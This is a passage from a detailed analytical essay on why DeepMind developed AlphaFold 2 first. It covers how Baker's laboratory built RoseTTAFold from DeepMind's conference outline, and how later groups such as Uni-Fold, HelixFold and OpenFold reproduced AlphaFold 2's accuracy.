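He had made a harsher version of this argument two years earlier in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. About ten DeepMind researchers had beaten dozens of academic groups with perhaps a few hundred researchers in total, which he called a serious indictment of academic science. He partly blamed the groups for keeping their discoveries secret until each CASP was over, so that they learned from each other only once every two years and could duplicate each other's work in the meantime. He thought Xu's predicted distances and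 Zhang's folding program might together have rivalled AlphaFold 1, but neither group knew what the other was doing. He also complained that university laboratories had almost no properly paid software engineers, although much of the work was training large models reliably.

DeepMind differed from its rivals in how many people could share results before publication. Its team, which grew from about half a dozen people to about 20, could compare results every day on one set of test proteins, and few academic groups had as many people on a single method. DeepMind was no more open with outsiders than its rivals were. couteiral recounts that when Jumper applied for his job, nobody at the interview would admit that the group worked on protein structure. The paper on AlphaFold 1 appeared in January 2020 without the code that prepares the network's inputs, and doctoral students at Oxford who tried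 to rebuild that part got no meaningful results. Baker's group, by contrast, released trRosetta between two rounds of CASP.

Stable staffing is a weaker explanation. Jumper's slides list 19 people for AlphaFold 1 and 34 for AlphaFold 2 two years later. Only 11 names appear on both lists, although some of the names belong to managers or outside collaborators. A smaller core stayed, including Jumper, Richard Evans and Tim Green, and the goal did not change. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that the team lasted eight years, longer than most doctorates or research grants.

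Like computing power, organisation can't explain why AlphaFold 2's design was so much better than its predecessor's. DeepMind was organised in much the same way in 2018, when it produced a good system that others overtook within two years. Its structure can explain why the team was able to abandon that system and continue through months of worse results, which a doctoral student with a thesis to finish or a professor with a grant to renew would have found much harder to justify.

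### Was the team replaceable?

AlQuraishi's first explanation, and the one he considers most important, is the people on the team. He objects to describing them as an "amorphous blob" and thinks that different people would probably have achieved a different result, even inside DeepMind.

This claim is difficult to test because nobody can rerun the project with another team. The record does show that the necessary mix of skills was rare. Kahn reports that DeepMind began with generalists in machine learning and then looked for a specialist in proteins. Jumper had trained as a physicist, simulated proteins on custom-built chips at D. E. Shaw Research, and turned to statistics and machine learning during his doctorate because he no longer had access to those chips. Even so, the method from his thesis took about a week and a lot of computing power to predict one protein.

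Few academics had experience with deep learning, though Xu built a deep network for predicting contacts around 2016. couteiral therefore overstates the case when he says that nobody in structural biology was using deep learning before 2018, the year his own supervisor took it up. Hassabis (2024), in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, also goes too far in crediting AlphaFold 1 with making modern machine learning a main component for the first time. couteiral mentions Xu's network but discounts it because it started from hand-built co-evolution features. AlphaFold 1 also started from co-evolution statistics, so by that standard it would hardly count either. The few experts outside DeepMind were spread over several laboratories, and by the late 2010s the hard parts of the problem were almost all machine learning.

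That makes a narrower version of AlQuraishi's claim more convincing. Another team with the same mix of skills might well have built something similar, but very few such teams existed in 2018. The large turnover between AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 also suggests that DeepMind could replace many team members, though perhaps not the few who led the design.

### Why drug companies stayed out

Protein structures matter far more to drug companies than to a search company. In 2018, AlQuraishi was furious that companies such as Novartis and Pfizer had let DeepMind, an outsider with almost no background in molecular science, win. He compared it to a drug company suddenly entering an image recognition contest and beating the whole technology industry. Some drug companies had private collections of crystal structures that rivalled or exceeded the PDB for certain protein families, but their researchers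 worked on individual drug programmes and hardly ever on general methods. AlQuraishi had good contacts in the industry and saw no sign that any company had a secret prediction system.

His 2020 post gives a good reason for their lack of interest. Finding the structure is an early step in developing a drug, and most of the cost comes later, so he argues that even quick, routine crystallography would not fundamentally change the business. Drug chemists also usually need the structure of a protein with a small molecule bound to it, often to better than 1 Å, and AlphaFold 2 predicted proteins without bound molecules. A company that needed a particular crystal structure could buy it for $120,000. The several million dollars that DeepMind probably spent on computing would have bought a few dozen structures of proteins the company chose.

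AlQuraishi still thinks the drug companies made a mistake. In his view, basic research attracts the best scientists, whose knowledge then helps the rest of the firm, and this is DeepMind's real value to Google. That benefit is real but slow and hard to measure, so a drug company might understandably have cut basic research first.

DeepMind could take on a problem with no obvious revenue. It lost £470 million in 2018, and its parent company, Alphabet, covered the loss. Hassabis lists three features that make a problem suitable for AI: an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein structure prediction had all three, and CASP publicly ranked entrants every two years. AlQuraishi adds that DeepMind is also drawn to results that attract attention.

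Any other AI laboratory could have seen the same features. By 2020 some had, since Tencent entered CASP14 and researchers at Facebook were building networks for protein sequences. Most technology companies had little commercial reason to go further, because predicting protein shapes did nothing for their main products. Weak incentives help to explain why DeepMind had so few well-funded competitors, but not why it did so much better than Tencent, which had money and competed.

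### How long would the field have needed?

Other groups had been working on most of AlphaFold 2's main ideas. AlQuraishi's group had been developing rotation-aware refinement, and after seeing DeepMind's talk he wrote that it was "a bit painful to get scooped here". RGN, NEMO, the MSA Transformer and Baker's program each had other parts of the design, but no group had combined them all.

The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in 2018, when Xu and Zhang each had half of a strong system. AlQuraishi thought that without AlphaFold 1 the field might not have combined the two halves until CASP14. By that estimate, AlphaFold 1 brought progress forward by about one CASP round, or two years. AlphaFold 2 combined more ideas, some of which showed no benefit until others were in place, so the field would probably have taken longer to assemble it.

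Other groups moved fast once they knew roughly what to build. By mid-2021, Baker's laboratory had built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2, from little more than the outline DeepMind gave at the conference. Other groups later retrained the full published design. This is strong evidence that university groups could run such a project and that DeepMind's team was not the only one with the skill to build such a network. It also makes it less likely that the hardware for the final training run was the main obstacle.

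The speed of the catch-up is much weaker evidence about how hard the design was to find, because the followers didn't have to repeat the search. They knew that high accuracy was possible and which kinds of ideas to try, so they could skip hundreds of failed experiments. Before CASP14, as AlQuraishi points out, nobody knew whether the search would take a year, a decade or a century. The few months the followers took are therefore only a lower limit on how long they would have needed without DeepMind's example.

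Extrapolating from past progress gives a better estimate. In 2020, other groups were 20 to 27 points behind AlphaFold 2 on the hardest targets. They would have closed that gap between the end of 2022 and 2026, depending on whether they kept up AlphaFold 1's pace or fell back to the usual one. Before CASP14, AlQuraishi expected a solution in the late 2020s, but he later admitted that the problem had turned out to be easier than people thought.

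The later part of that range seems more likely. The fast pace after 2018 owed a lot to DeepMind, since trRosetta and several other systems followed AlphaFold 1. Enlarging the existing networks had also stopped helping much, and further progress required designs that at first performed no better. But the use of attention was spreading quickly through machine learning, and somebody would probably have combined it with full alignments and end-to-end training within a few years. If DeepMind had never entered the field, the date might have been another two years or so later.

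DeepMind's project took four years, from 2016 to 2020. AlQuraishi argues that if the same research had taken ten years, several laboratories would have developed and published these ideas, along with others that DeepMind never thought of. He would still rather have AlphaFold 2, but he thinks the field lost some ideas that might have helped with problems other than protein structure. Once a solution exists, it is hard for an academic to publish a different one.

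## How close did RoseTTAFold come, and how soon?

On 15 June 2021, 28 weeks after the CASP14 results, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington posted a preprint on RoseTTAFold, a system inspired by AlphaFold 2. On the CASP14 targets, it was clearly more accurate than the group's own second-place entry but less accurate than AlphaFold 2. The group had no access to DeepMind's code or weights, and no published design to follow, so it built its own design from the outline DeepMind had given at the conference.

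### From the conference talk to the released code

DeepMind's results became public on 30 November 2020, and the team described AlphaFold 2 in a brief talk the next day. According to Portside's *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, a reprint of a *Nature* news story, the company promised a full paper and public software but gave few other details. Baker recalled "a fair amount of doom and gloom" among academics, who didn't know how to keep working on a problem that someone else had solved in private. Minkyung Baek, who led the work on RoseTTAFold, felt at the time that she had lost her job.

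In its preprint, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021), the group complained about the talk, citing the "relatively little information provided on the method at the meeting". In the version *Science* published a month later, they wrote more politely that researchers were eager for details beyond the overall framework.

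| Date | Event | Weeks after the results |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2020 | CASP14 results | 0 |
| 1 December 2020 | DeepMind's talk | 0 |
| 11 May 2021 | *Nature* receives DeepMind's paper | 23 |
| 15 May 2021 | RoseTTAFold enters CAMEO, a continuous blind test | 24 |
| 7 June 2021 | *Science* receives the Baker group's paper | 27 |
| 15 June 2021 | RoseTTAFold preprint and public server | 28 |
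| 15 July 2021 | Both papers, with DeepMind's code and weights | 32 |
| 22 July 2021 | DeepMind's database of predicted structures | 33 |

The RoseTTAFold preprint may have hastened DeepMind's release, but it wasn't the original reason for it. DeepMind had promised the paper and the software in December, and *Nature* received the manuscript five weeks before the preprint appeared. The software also needed preparation. John Jumper said that the public version ran about 16 times faster than the one DeepMind used in CASP14. However, *Nature* published the paper only two months after submission, as an unedited manuscript, on the same day that the rival paper appeared in *Science*. Competition may have sped up this last stage, but a journal might have hurried with such a prominent result anyway.

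For one month, RoseTTAFold was the most accurate predictor that outside scientists could use. At first they could use it only by submitting proteins to a server. The Institute for Protein Design (2021), where Baker's group works, counted more than 4,500 submissions in that month. The group released its code and weights in July but restricted the weights to non-commercial use.

From 15 July, anyone with a suitable computer could run DeepMind's model and get the same accuracy. Chemistry World's *Machine learning delivers ‘human genome’ moment for proteins* reports that a week later DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory released 350,000 predicted structures, including those of all 20,000 or so human proteins. Many biologists could then look up a prediction without running the model. DeepMind therefore had exclusive access to this level of accuracy for 32 weeks, until it gave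 the system away. No other group had yet built one as accurate.

### Five ideas from DeepMind's talk

Baek and colleagues list five advances that DeepMind described at the conference:

1. Start from the raw alignment instead of co-evolution statistics calculated from it.
2. Replace convolution with attention, which can link residues that are far apart in the chain.
3. Keep one track for the sequences and one for the distance map, and pass information back and forth between them.
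4. Refine the atom coordinates directly with a rotation-aware network.
5. Train the whole system end to end, from the error in the final structure.

This is a fair outline of AlphaFold 2, but it omits much of the design that DeepMind later published, including triangle updates, recycling, the hidden-residue task and self-distillation. The talk also seems to have misled outsiders about which parts mattered. Du (2021), in a guide to the trRosetta server, attributes the advance mostly to end-to-end training with a rotation-aware attention network. DeepMind later found in tests that removing the rotation-aware module alone hardly reduced accuracy.

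Baker's group therefore had to experiment to find out how to connect the parts. In the supplement to their paper, Baek and colleagues compare about a dozen trial networks. One of their measures is contact accuracy, which works like CASP's contact precision but covers five times as many predictions, one for each residue in the protein. They report the gain from four of the changes.

| Change | Gain in contact accuracy (percentage points) |
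|---|---|
| Learn from the raw alignment instead of precomputed statistics | 2 |
| Use attention instead of convolution to refine the pair table | 2 |
| Let the pair table directly set which alignment columns exchange information, instead of using general cross-attention | 4 |
| Make all sequences share one attention pattern along the chain | 2 |

None of these changes produced a large gain by itself, which fits Jumper's account of many moderate gains at DeepMind. The largest gain, 4 points, came from changing how the pair table updates the alignment table, a step the group calls the most distinctive feature of AlphaFold 2. This figure is the difference between two ways of doing the update, so the update as a whole could contribute more. The group knew from the outline in the talk to include such a step, but not how to build it.

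### How the three-track network works

AlphaFold 2 calculates coordinates after its Evoformer has finished with the alignment and pair tables. Baker's group reasoned that even a rough structure could help the network to interpret those tables, so it added a third track for the coordinates. The network works as follows:

1. It turns up to 1,000 aligned sequences into an alignment table, and builds a pair table from the target's sequence and up to ten templates.
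2. Eight two-track blocks refine both tables. Each block applies attention to the alignment, detects linked mutations with an outer product and combines the result with the pair table. It then refines the pair table and uses it to update the alignment.
3. A small additional network makes a first guess at the structure by predicting the positions of three backbone atoms in every residue.
4. Five three-track blocks continue the exchange between the tables and also move the atoms. For the movement they use the SE(3)-Transformer, the rotation-aware network by Fabian Fuchs and colleagues. To limit the computation, each residue receives information only from its 128 nearest neighbours, or 64 in the last three blocks.
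5. Within each of these blocks, the new structure also updates the alignment table. The network calculates four attention maps, which cover residues within 8, 12, 16 and 20 Å of each other.

Suppose the current structure places residues 20 and 95 at a distance of 10 Å. The three wider maps allow information to pass between columns 20 and 95 of the alignment, but the 8 Å map does not. In the next block, the network can move the two residues closer together if it finds linked mutations there, or farther apart if it finds none.

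The Baker group found that this three-track design was more accurate than two-track networks trained on the same proteins. Since most of the design was also the same, this is good evidence that the third track helps. AlphaFold 2 gets a similar benefit from recycling, which the group leaves out when it describes AlphaFold 2 as dealing with coordinates only at the end.

Memory limits forced another difference. The group couldn't train on large proteins whole, so it showed the network two separate stretches of a chain at a time, 260 residues in total. To predict a new protein, the program runs many such pairs of stretches, each 150 residues long, and averages the predicted distances and orientations. This was more accurate than predicting the whole chain at once. The group's explanation is that a protein can have more than 10,000 relatives, but the network could hold only 1,000, and working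 in pieces lets the program select the most relevant ones for each region.

The program can then produce the final structure in two ways. In the end-to-end version, further rotation-aware layers calculate the backbone. In the other version, PyRosetta, a Python edition of the group's older Rosetta software, builds a complete structure from the predicted distances and orientations. The PyRosetta version was more accurate, so the best form of RoseTTAFold still used a separate program for its last step, as trRosetta had, even though end-to-end training was on the list of ideas from the talk. Baek and colleagues attributed the end-to-end version's lower accuracy to memory limits and its lack of side chains, and expected it to catch up eventually.

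### The talk, and the knowledge that it could be done

DeepMind helped its rivals in two ways in 2020. Its CASP14 scores showed that near-experimental accuracy was possible, and its talk outlined a design that achieved it. GeekWire quotes Baker as acknowledging that "our work is really based on their advances".

Most of RoseTTAFold's parts were available without the talk. Its outer product comes from CopulaNet, another group's program that infers co-evolution directly from an alignment. Its shared attention pattern comes from Facebook's MSA Transformer, and the SE(3)-Transformer had been public since 2020. The talk supplied a short list of parts that worked together and the idea of letting the pair table change how the network processes the alignment. The Baker group added the third track itself.

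From the scores alone, the group would have known that something far better than trRosetta existed, but not which ideas to try. With the outline, it could test combinations of five ideas instead of searching the whole field. RoseTTAFold entered its first blind test in mid-May, and the final network took about four weeks to train, so the group probably settled the main design within about four and a half months of the talk. It is hard to imagine the group finding a design that quickly without the outline. The scores probably mattered more for its decision to put that much work into an untested design when it already had the second-best system in the world.

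Nobody can separate the effect of seeing AlphaFold 2's scores from the effect of hearing DeepMind's talk, because the same groups had access to both. Skill clearly mattered too, since many groups had this information and Baker's was the first to release a strong result.

### Accuracy on the CASP14 targets

RoseTTAFold's average TM-score was clearly higher than that of the group's CASP14 entry and those of the two best automatic servers, and lower than AlphaFold 2's. Baek and colleagues show the averages as a bar chart without printing the values, so the exact share of the gap that RoseTTAFold closed is uncertain. It is

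share closed = (RoseTTAFold − Baker entry) / (AlphaFold 2 − Baker entry)

The class averages in the review *Protein Structure Prediction*, weighted by the number of CASP14 units in each class, come to about 0.91 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.74 for the best of the leading rivals. Using 0.74 as a stand-in for the Baker entry gives an estimated gap of 0.17 between it and AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold would have closed about a third of that gap with an average of 0.80, and about two thirds with an average of 0.85.

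The errors in ångströms suggest that a good part of the gap remained. On CASP14 targets, RoseTTAFold's more confident models, those with a predicted lDDT above 0.8, had an average backbone error of 2.6 Å. AlphaFold 2's median error over all its targets, confident or not, was 1.6 Å by AlQuraishi's figure. A few bad models affect an average more than a median, so the true difference may be smaller. In the preprint, the group had reported an average error of 1.5 Å for models at the same confidence level, but on a different set of known structures, so the CASP14 figure is better for this comparison.

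RoseTTAFold also resembled AlphaFold 2 in that its accuracy depended less on the depth of the alignment than the accuracy of trRosetta and the other CASP14 methods did.

The comparison was not blind. CASP's file listing shows that the organisers had put together a public set of the target structures by 29 November 2020, so a careless group could have trained on the answers. Baker's group took two precautions:

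- It trained only on the 208,659 protein chains that the PDB had released by 17 February 2020, three months before CASP14 sent out its first sequences.
- It used a separate template database for the CASP14 tests, according to a copy of the program's instructions on GitLink. The standard one dates from March 2021, so it could have contained some of the answers.

These steps should have kept the target structures out of both the training data and the templates. The predictions were also fully automatic, so nobody could adjust a model by hand. But the group could see how each design scored on the CASP14 targets before choosing what to publish, while entrants in 2020 had to submit their predictions before seeing any scores. RoseTTAFold's result may therefore slightly overstate its accuracy, in which case the true gap to AlphaFold 2 would be a little wider.

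### Tests on newer proteins

CAMEO, the Continuous Automated Model Evaluation, avoids this problem. It sends servers the sequences of proteins whose structures the PDB is about to release, then scores the predictions once the structures are out. The preprint covers RoseTTAFold's first 28 targets of medium or high difficulty. By 19 June the number had reached 69, and Baek and colleagues report that RoseTTAFold outperformed every other server in the test. It led on both the lDDT score used in the preprint and the TM-score used in the final paper.

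However, the competition in CAMEO was weaker than in CASP14. The servers the group names include its own older Robetta, the established SWISS-MODEL and a baseline that copies the best single template, but not AlphaFold 2. The CAMEO results therefore confirm that RoseTTAFold was much better than what biologists had been using, but they do not show how close it came to AlphaFold 2.

Four unsolved crystal structures provided a harder test. Experimenters had X-ray data for each but had failed to solve it by molecular replacement, and, as with the receptor T1100 in CASP14, there were no solved structures to copy. They could solve all four with RoseTTAFold's models but none with trRosetta's.

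One of the four was glycine N-acyltransferase, an enzyme from cattle. Molecular replacement software scores each placement of a model in the crystal, and a score of 60 or more almost always means the placement is correct. The best related structure in the PDB reached only 11, even when the researchers put it in the right position. RoseTTAFold's five models scored between 88 and 148. When the researchers gave less weight to the parts where the network had low confidence, the scores rose to between 117 and 188.

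Another was Lrbp, a secreted fungal protein whose structure researchers had tried and failed to solve over four years. RoseTTAFold's standard models also failed. The group succeeded only after varying the alignments to get more diverse models and removing the residues with large predicted errors. RoseTTAFold was thus accurate enough, though sometimes only barely, for work that earlier academic programs couldn't do.

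RoseTTAFold could also predict the structures of protein complexes, which AlphaFold 2 had not been designed for. The network had trained only on single proteins, but it had learned from pairs of separate stretches of a chain, so the group tried giving it two or three different proteins. Many of the resulting complexes had TM-scores above 0.8. Predictions were better when more sequences were available, probably because residues that touch across two proteins also mutate together.

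### Hardware, speed and the remaining shortfall

The final network has 130 million parameters, and training it took about four weeks on eight V100 GPUs, or about 5,400 GPU-hours. That is roughly a ninth of couteiral's estimate for training AlphaFold 2, which used faster chips, and about four times what the group said it had used for its CASP14 models. Microsoft gave the group free computing time and expertise, so it had somewhat more to work with than an ordinary university budget.

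For a protein of fewer than 400 residues, the end-to-end version needs about ten minutes on an RTX 2080 gaming graphics card. The PyRosetta version needs five minutes on the same card and another hour on 15 processor cores. The search for related sequences and templates takes about an hour and a half more, which the Institute for Protein Design left out when it advertised "as little as ten minutes on a single gaming computer".

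In the preprint, the group offered two possible reasons why RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Limited memory had restricted the size of RoseTTAFold's networks, and DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on each prediction, whereas RoseTTAFold made a single pass. In the final paper, the group added that DeepMind might also have a better architecture or a better measure of error for training.

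The amount of computing per prediction now looks like the weakest of these explanations, because Portside describes DeepMind's public version as comparable in speed to RoseTTAFold. Baker's group also tried using more computing for each protein, by feeding predicted structures back in as templates and by varying the alignment. Some of the extra models were better, but the program couldn't reliably identify them.

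Memory limited both the length of the training stretches and the number of sequences. Baek suggested DeepMind's expertise as another possible reason, saying, "We don't have any deep-learning engineers in our lab." Jinbo Xu, whose group had pioneered deep networks for contact prediction, also suspected that DeepMind owed its success to engineering skill and computing power.

DeepMind's paper gave more support to the explanation the Baker group had added last. RoseTTAFold's training did not include self-distillation, the hidden-residue task or recycling, all of which had improved accuracy in DeepMind's ablations. None of these was among the five ideas from the talk, and only after DeepMind published them could the Baker group start to adopt them in its next version, RoseTTAFold2.

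## When did other groups match AlphaFold 2 in full?

Other scientists could match AlphaFold 2's accuracy from 15 July 2021 by running the trained model, which DeepMind released that day. Nine months later, a Chinese company became the first to claim that it had trained an equally accurate copy. The best candidate for a match among systems with a different design is RoseTTAFold2, which Baker's laboratory released in May 2023, but it used several of AlphaFold 2's ideas and was trained partly on AlphaFold 2's predictions.

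The table measures each lag from the CASP14 results of 30 November 2020 and from DeepMind's release of its paper, code and weights.

| System | Developer | What it took from AlphaFold 2 | Date | Months after CASP14 | Months after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, public version | DeepMind | – | 15 July 2021 | 7 | 0 |
| ColabFold | Academic team in Germany, South Korea, Japan and the US | Weights | August 2021 (preprint) | 8 | 1 |
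| Uni-Fold, first version | DP Technology, Beijing | Design and code | 8 December 2021 | 12 | 5 |
| Uni-Fold, parity claimed | DP Technology | Design and code | 22 April 2022 | 17 | 9 |
| HelixFold | Baidu | Design | July 2022 | 19–20 | 12 |
| ESMFold | Meta | Parts of the design | July 2022 | 19–20 | 12 |
| OmegaFold | Helixon | Some ideas | July 2022 | 19–20 | 12 |
| OpenFold, results | AlQuraishi's laboratory and partners | Design, and predictions for training | November 2022 | 24 | 16 |
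| RoseTTAFold2 | Baker's laboratory | Some ideas, and predictions for training | May 2023 | 30 | 22 |

### Running DeepMind's model

DeepMind's public version was free but awkward to install. Its sequence databases took up terabytes of disk space, and searching them could take hours for a single protein. *ColabFold* (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, 2022) removed most of this burden by running DeepMind's weights with a much faster search for related sequences. According to the review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, ColabFold loses very little accuracy and can predict proteins of up to 1,000 residues on Google Colaboratory, a service that lets people run code on Google's computers through a web browser.

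Users also soon found that the model could do things it had not been trained for. In 2021 Minkyung Baek of Baker's group reported on Twitter that AlphaFold 2 could model two proteins bound together if the user added a large number to the residue positions of the second. The network then treated them as a single chain with a long gap between them. Later that year DeepMind got better results by retraining the network on real complexes, and called the new version AlphaFold-Multimer.

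### What rivals added at CASP15

DeepMind did not enter CASP15, held in 2022, but most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2. The organisers had already adapted the contest to its success. *New prediction categories in CASP15* lists three categories they dropped after CASP14: contact prediction, refinement, and independent estimates of how accurate a single-protein model is.

Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, compared the entries with two control runs, one using DeepMind's software as of March 2022, run in the standard way, and the other using ColabFold. The assessors count a model with a GDT_TS of 45 as having the correct fold, and one with a GDT_TS of 90 as about as close to the experimental structure as two crystal structures of the same protein are to each other.

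| Entry | Correct fold | GDT_TS of 90 or more | Median GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZYFoldings | 94.4% | 49.5% | 89.7 |
| Yang | 97.2% | 47.2% | 89.3 |
| UM-TBM | 96.3% | 42.2% | 87.4 |
| ColabFold | 85.3% | 38.5% | 86.7 |
| Standard AlphaFold 2 | 85.3% | 34.9% | 85.9 |
| ESM-single-sequence | 77.4% | 20.4% | 77.7 |

The winner, PEZYFoldings, beat the standard AlphaFold 2 run by less than 4 points on the median target. The difference was larger on the hardest targets. The standard run got the fold wrong on 16 of 109 evaluation units, while UM-TBM, the server from Zhang's group, did so on only four.

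Most of this advantage came from giving the network better alignments. The leading groups searched more databases, built several alignments for each protein, ran the network on each alignment and chose among the results. Target T1130, for instance, is a small aphid protein with no known relatives in the main public databases, but a few groups apparently found related sequences elsewhere, including some in the supporting information of a published paper, and produced good models.

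Other groups combined AlphaFold 2 with their own software. UM-TBM used AlphaFold 2's predictions to guide the older I-TASSER simulation, and Yang-Server chose between AlphaFold 2's models and those of trRosettaX2, a descendant of trRosetta. The two highest-ranked groups also seem to have placed side chains more accurately than DeepMind had in CASP14.

These groups therefore beat a default run of AlphaFold 2, mostly by using AlphaFold 2 more carefully. They may not have beaten what DeepMind could have done with the same model, since its team also worked on difficult targets by hand in 2020. None of the medians reached the 92.4 that DeepMind scored at CASP14. Harder targets probably explain much of that shortfall, as 39 of the 109 units were free-modelling targets, compared with 23 of 96 in 2020.

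The improvement was larger for protein complexes. Björn Wallner of Linköping University, one of the top performers in that category, used AFsample, which generated about 6,000 models per complex instead of AlphaFold-Multimer's usual 25. It randomly switched off parts of the network each time to vary the models. Wallner reported that this raised the average DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how well two proteins fit together, from 0.41 to 0.55 with the same input data. AFsample still used DeepMind's weights, so its gain came from extra computing rather than a better network.

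### Why retraining was hard

Retraining AlphaFold 2 took several months even after DeepMind had published the full design. *PSP* (2022) notes that DeepMind had released the code that runs the model but not the code that trains it. DeepMind also did not release its training alignments. According to *PSP*, the best public training set at the time had 15,000 sequences and came from the groups behind trRosetta, and preparing training data for a million proteins typically takes millions of hours of processor time.

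Memory was another difficulty. *HelixFold* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2022) compares AlphaFold 2 with a small version of the language model GPT-3. AlphaFold 2 has only 93 million parameters, compared with the language model's 1.3 billion, but one of its blocks needs up to 22.5 gigabytes of memory in training, while a block of the language model needs about an eighth of a gigabyte. Most of AlphaFold 2's memory holds intermediate results for its large alignment and pair tables, not the parameters.

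To train the network on an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, Baidu's team had to discard most of these intermediate results and recalculate them when needed, as DeepMind had done. The team also merged thousands of small calculations into larger ones, which made training considerably faster.

### Were the copies as accurate?

Three groups reported copies of AlphaFold 2 that were about as accurate as the original, but their evidence varies in strength. The table gives one direct comparison for each.

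| System | Test | Copy | AlphaFold 2 | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-Fold | CASP14, lDDT | 86 | Slightly lower | Not stated, but about 2.2 times as fast as AlphaFold 2 |
| HelixFold | 371 CAMEO proteins, GDT_TS | 86.6 | 86.8 | About 23,000 GPU-hours |
| OpenFold | 90 CASP15 domains, GDT_TS | 73.8 | 74.6 | About 50,000 GPU-hours |

Uni-Fold's claim of parity is the earliest and the hardest to verify. DP Technology modified DeepMind's code so that it could train a model, and released the result in December 2021. The developers' notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Uni-Fold* call it the first open-source project to reproduce AlphaFold 2's training from scratch. The developers first claimed parity in April 2022, according to the project history in Ecosyste.ms' *Uni-Fold-jax* (2021). At that point outsiders could use the improved model through a web service, but they could not inspect its code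 until the company released it on 1 August.

A few days later, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Uni-Fold* that they had equaled or exceeded AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and that their model for complexes beat AlphaFold-Multimer by about 2% on the TM-score. In July, Baidu's team had still described Uni-Fold, OpenFold and two other projects as attempts, and called comparable accuracy difficult to achieve.

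HelixFold scored slightly above AlphaFold 2 on some measures and slightly below it on others. On the CAMEO proteins, its TM-score was 0.889 to AlphaFold 2's 0.886, but on the stricter GDT_HA it scored 74.4 to AlphaFold 2's 75.5. On the CASP14 proteins, its lDDT was about a point lower. Wang and colleagues don't say how much of this could be chance, but differences this small would hardly matter to a user.

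OpenFold has the strongest evidence of matching AlphaFold 2 in full. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes a rebuilt version that follows AlphaFold 2's calculations exactly, so each program can run the other's weights. The team began the code in 2021, but OpenFold was still training during much of CASP15, so they tested it on the targets afterwards. It did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on 45 of the 90 domains.

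The 95% confidence interval for OpenFold's mean runs from 68.6 to 78.8, and AlphaFold 2's from 69.7 to 79.2. These intervals are wide mainly because some proteins are much harder than others, which affects both systems equally. The even split on the same proteins is therefore better evidence of parity than the overlap of the intervals.

CASP15 is also a fairer test of OpenFold than CAMEO, on which OpenFold and AlphaFold 2 scored almost the same. The team used CAMEO scores to choose which snapshots of the network to keep, whereas CASP15 took place after the team had collected OpenFold's training data.

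The training figures were estimated in different ways. Wang and colleagues timed 100 training steps and multiplied by the number of steps in a full run. They estimated that HelixFold would take 7.5 days on 128 A100s and that AlphaFold 2 would take 11 days on 128 TPUv3 cores. Using up to 512 GPUs would cut HelixFold's time to 5.3 days but raise the total compute from about 23,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours. The OpenFold team reported 50,000 GPU-hours for its own training, or about seven weeks on its cluster of 44 A100s.

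Few university laboratories could have paid for this much computing time on their own. OpenFold's team thanks the Flatiron Institute, Stability AI, the Texas Advanced Computing Center and the chip maker NVIDIA, among others, for providing it.

### How quickly OpenFold learned

OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of its training time, and 95% after 2,500 GPU-hours. The remaining 47,500 GPU-hours added only a few points of lDDT.

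The network learned to predict short stretches of the chain before whole proteins. After 1,000 training steps, its GDT_TS was above 50 on fragments of ten residues but below 10 on complete chains. By step 3,000, it scored about 90 on the fragments and 70 on complete chains. Helices, the most common regular structure in proteins, appeared before sheets, and rarer structures came later.

Ahdritz and colleagues found that the last phase of training, on longer stretches of protein, had only a modest effect on accuracy, even for proteins of more than 500 residues. It mostly corrected impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms. DeepMind had seen a gain of almost 10 points from longer stretches on the pieces of the RNA polymerase T1044, but that protein has 2,180 residues, so both results may be right.

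This speed suggests that a lack of computing power held other groups back less before 2020 than the length of a full run implies. A group with four A100s would have needed about 17 months for a full run but could have reached 90% of the final accuracy in 16 days, which is enough to show that a design is far better than its predecessors. Older GPUs would have taken longer, and a short run could easily have missed many of DeepMind's improvements, which were worth less than a point each. Still, a university group that knew what to test could have tested the main idea without DeepMind's hardware.

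It might also have given up too early. In some of OpenFold's training runs, lDDT, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 for more than 10,000 steps before suddenly rising above 0.8. In one set of five runs, two learned quickly, two learned late and one never did.

OpenFold's developers traced the problem to the cap on the frame-aligned point error. Early in training, most errors are far above the cap, so a small improvement in the structure doesn't change the score and the network learns nothing from it. The original procedure applied the cap to every protein in nine out of ten batches. The developers instead applied it to about nine out of ten proteins within each batch, so that every batch had some uncapped errors to learn from. All 15 runs with this change learned quickly.

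Ahdritz and colleagues could not tell whether the fault was in AlphaFold 2's method or in their own code. But they knew from DeepMind's results that the design worked, so they had good reason to keep looking for the cause. A group that had invented the same design in 2019 would not have known that it worked.

### How little data it needed

The team also trained OpenFold on small random samples of the PDB. With 10,000 protein chains, about 7.6% of the full set, it passed an lDDT of 0.81 after 7,000 steps. With all the chains, it peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. With only 1,000 chains, it reached 0.64.

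This last result is the basis of Jumper's remark that AlphaFold 2's design was worth a hundred times as much data. AlphaFold 1, which trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median lDDT of 0.62 at CASP13. The factor of a hundred is only a rough guide, because the two scores come from different proteins, and those in CASP13 were probably harder than OpenFold's CAMEO set.

The variety of proteins in the training data mattered more than their number. The researchers grouped the proteins by topology, the overall arrangement of their helices and strands, and removed whole groups.

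| Share of topologies kept | lDDT on CAMEO |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.68 |
| 5% | 0.57 |

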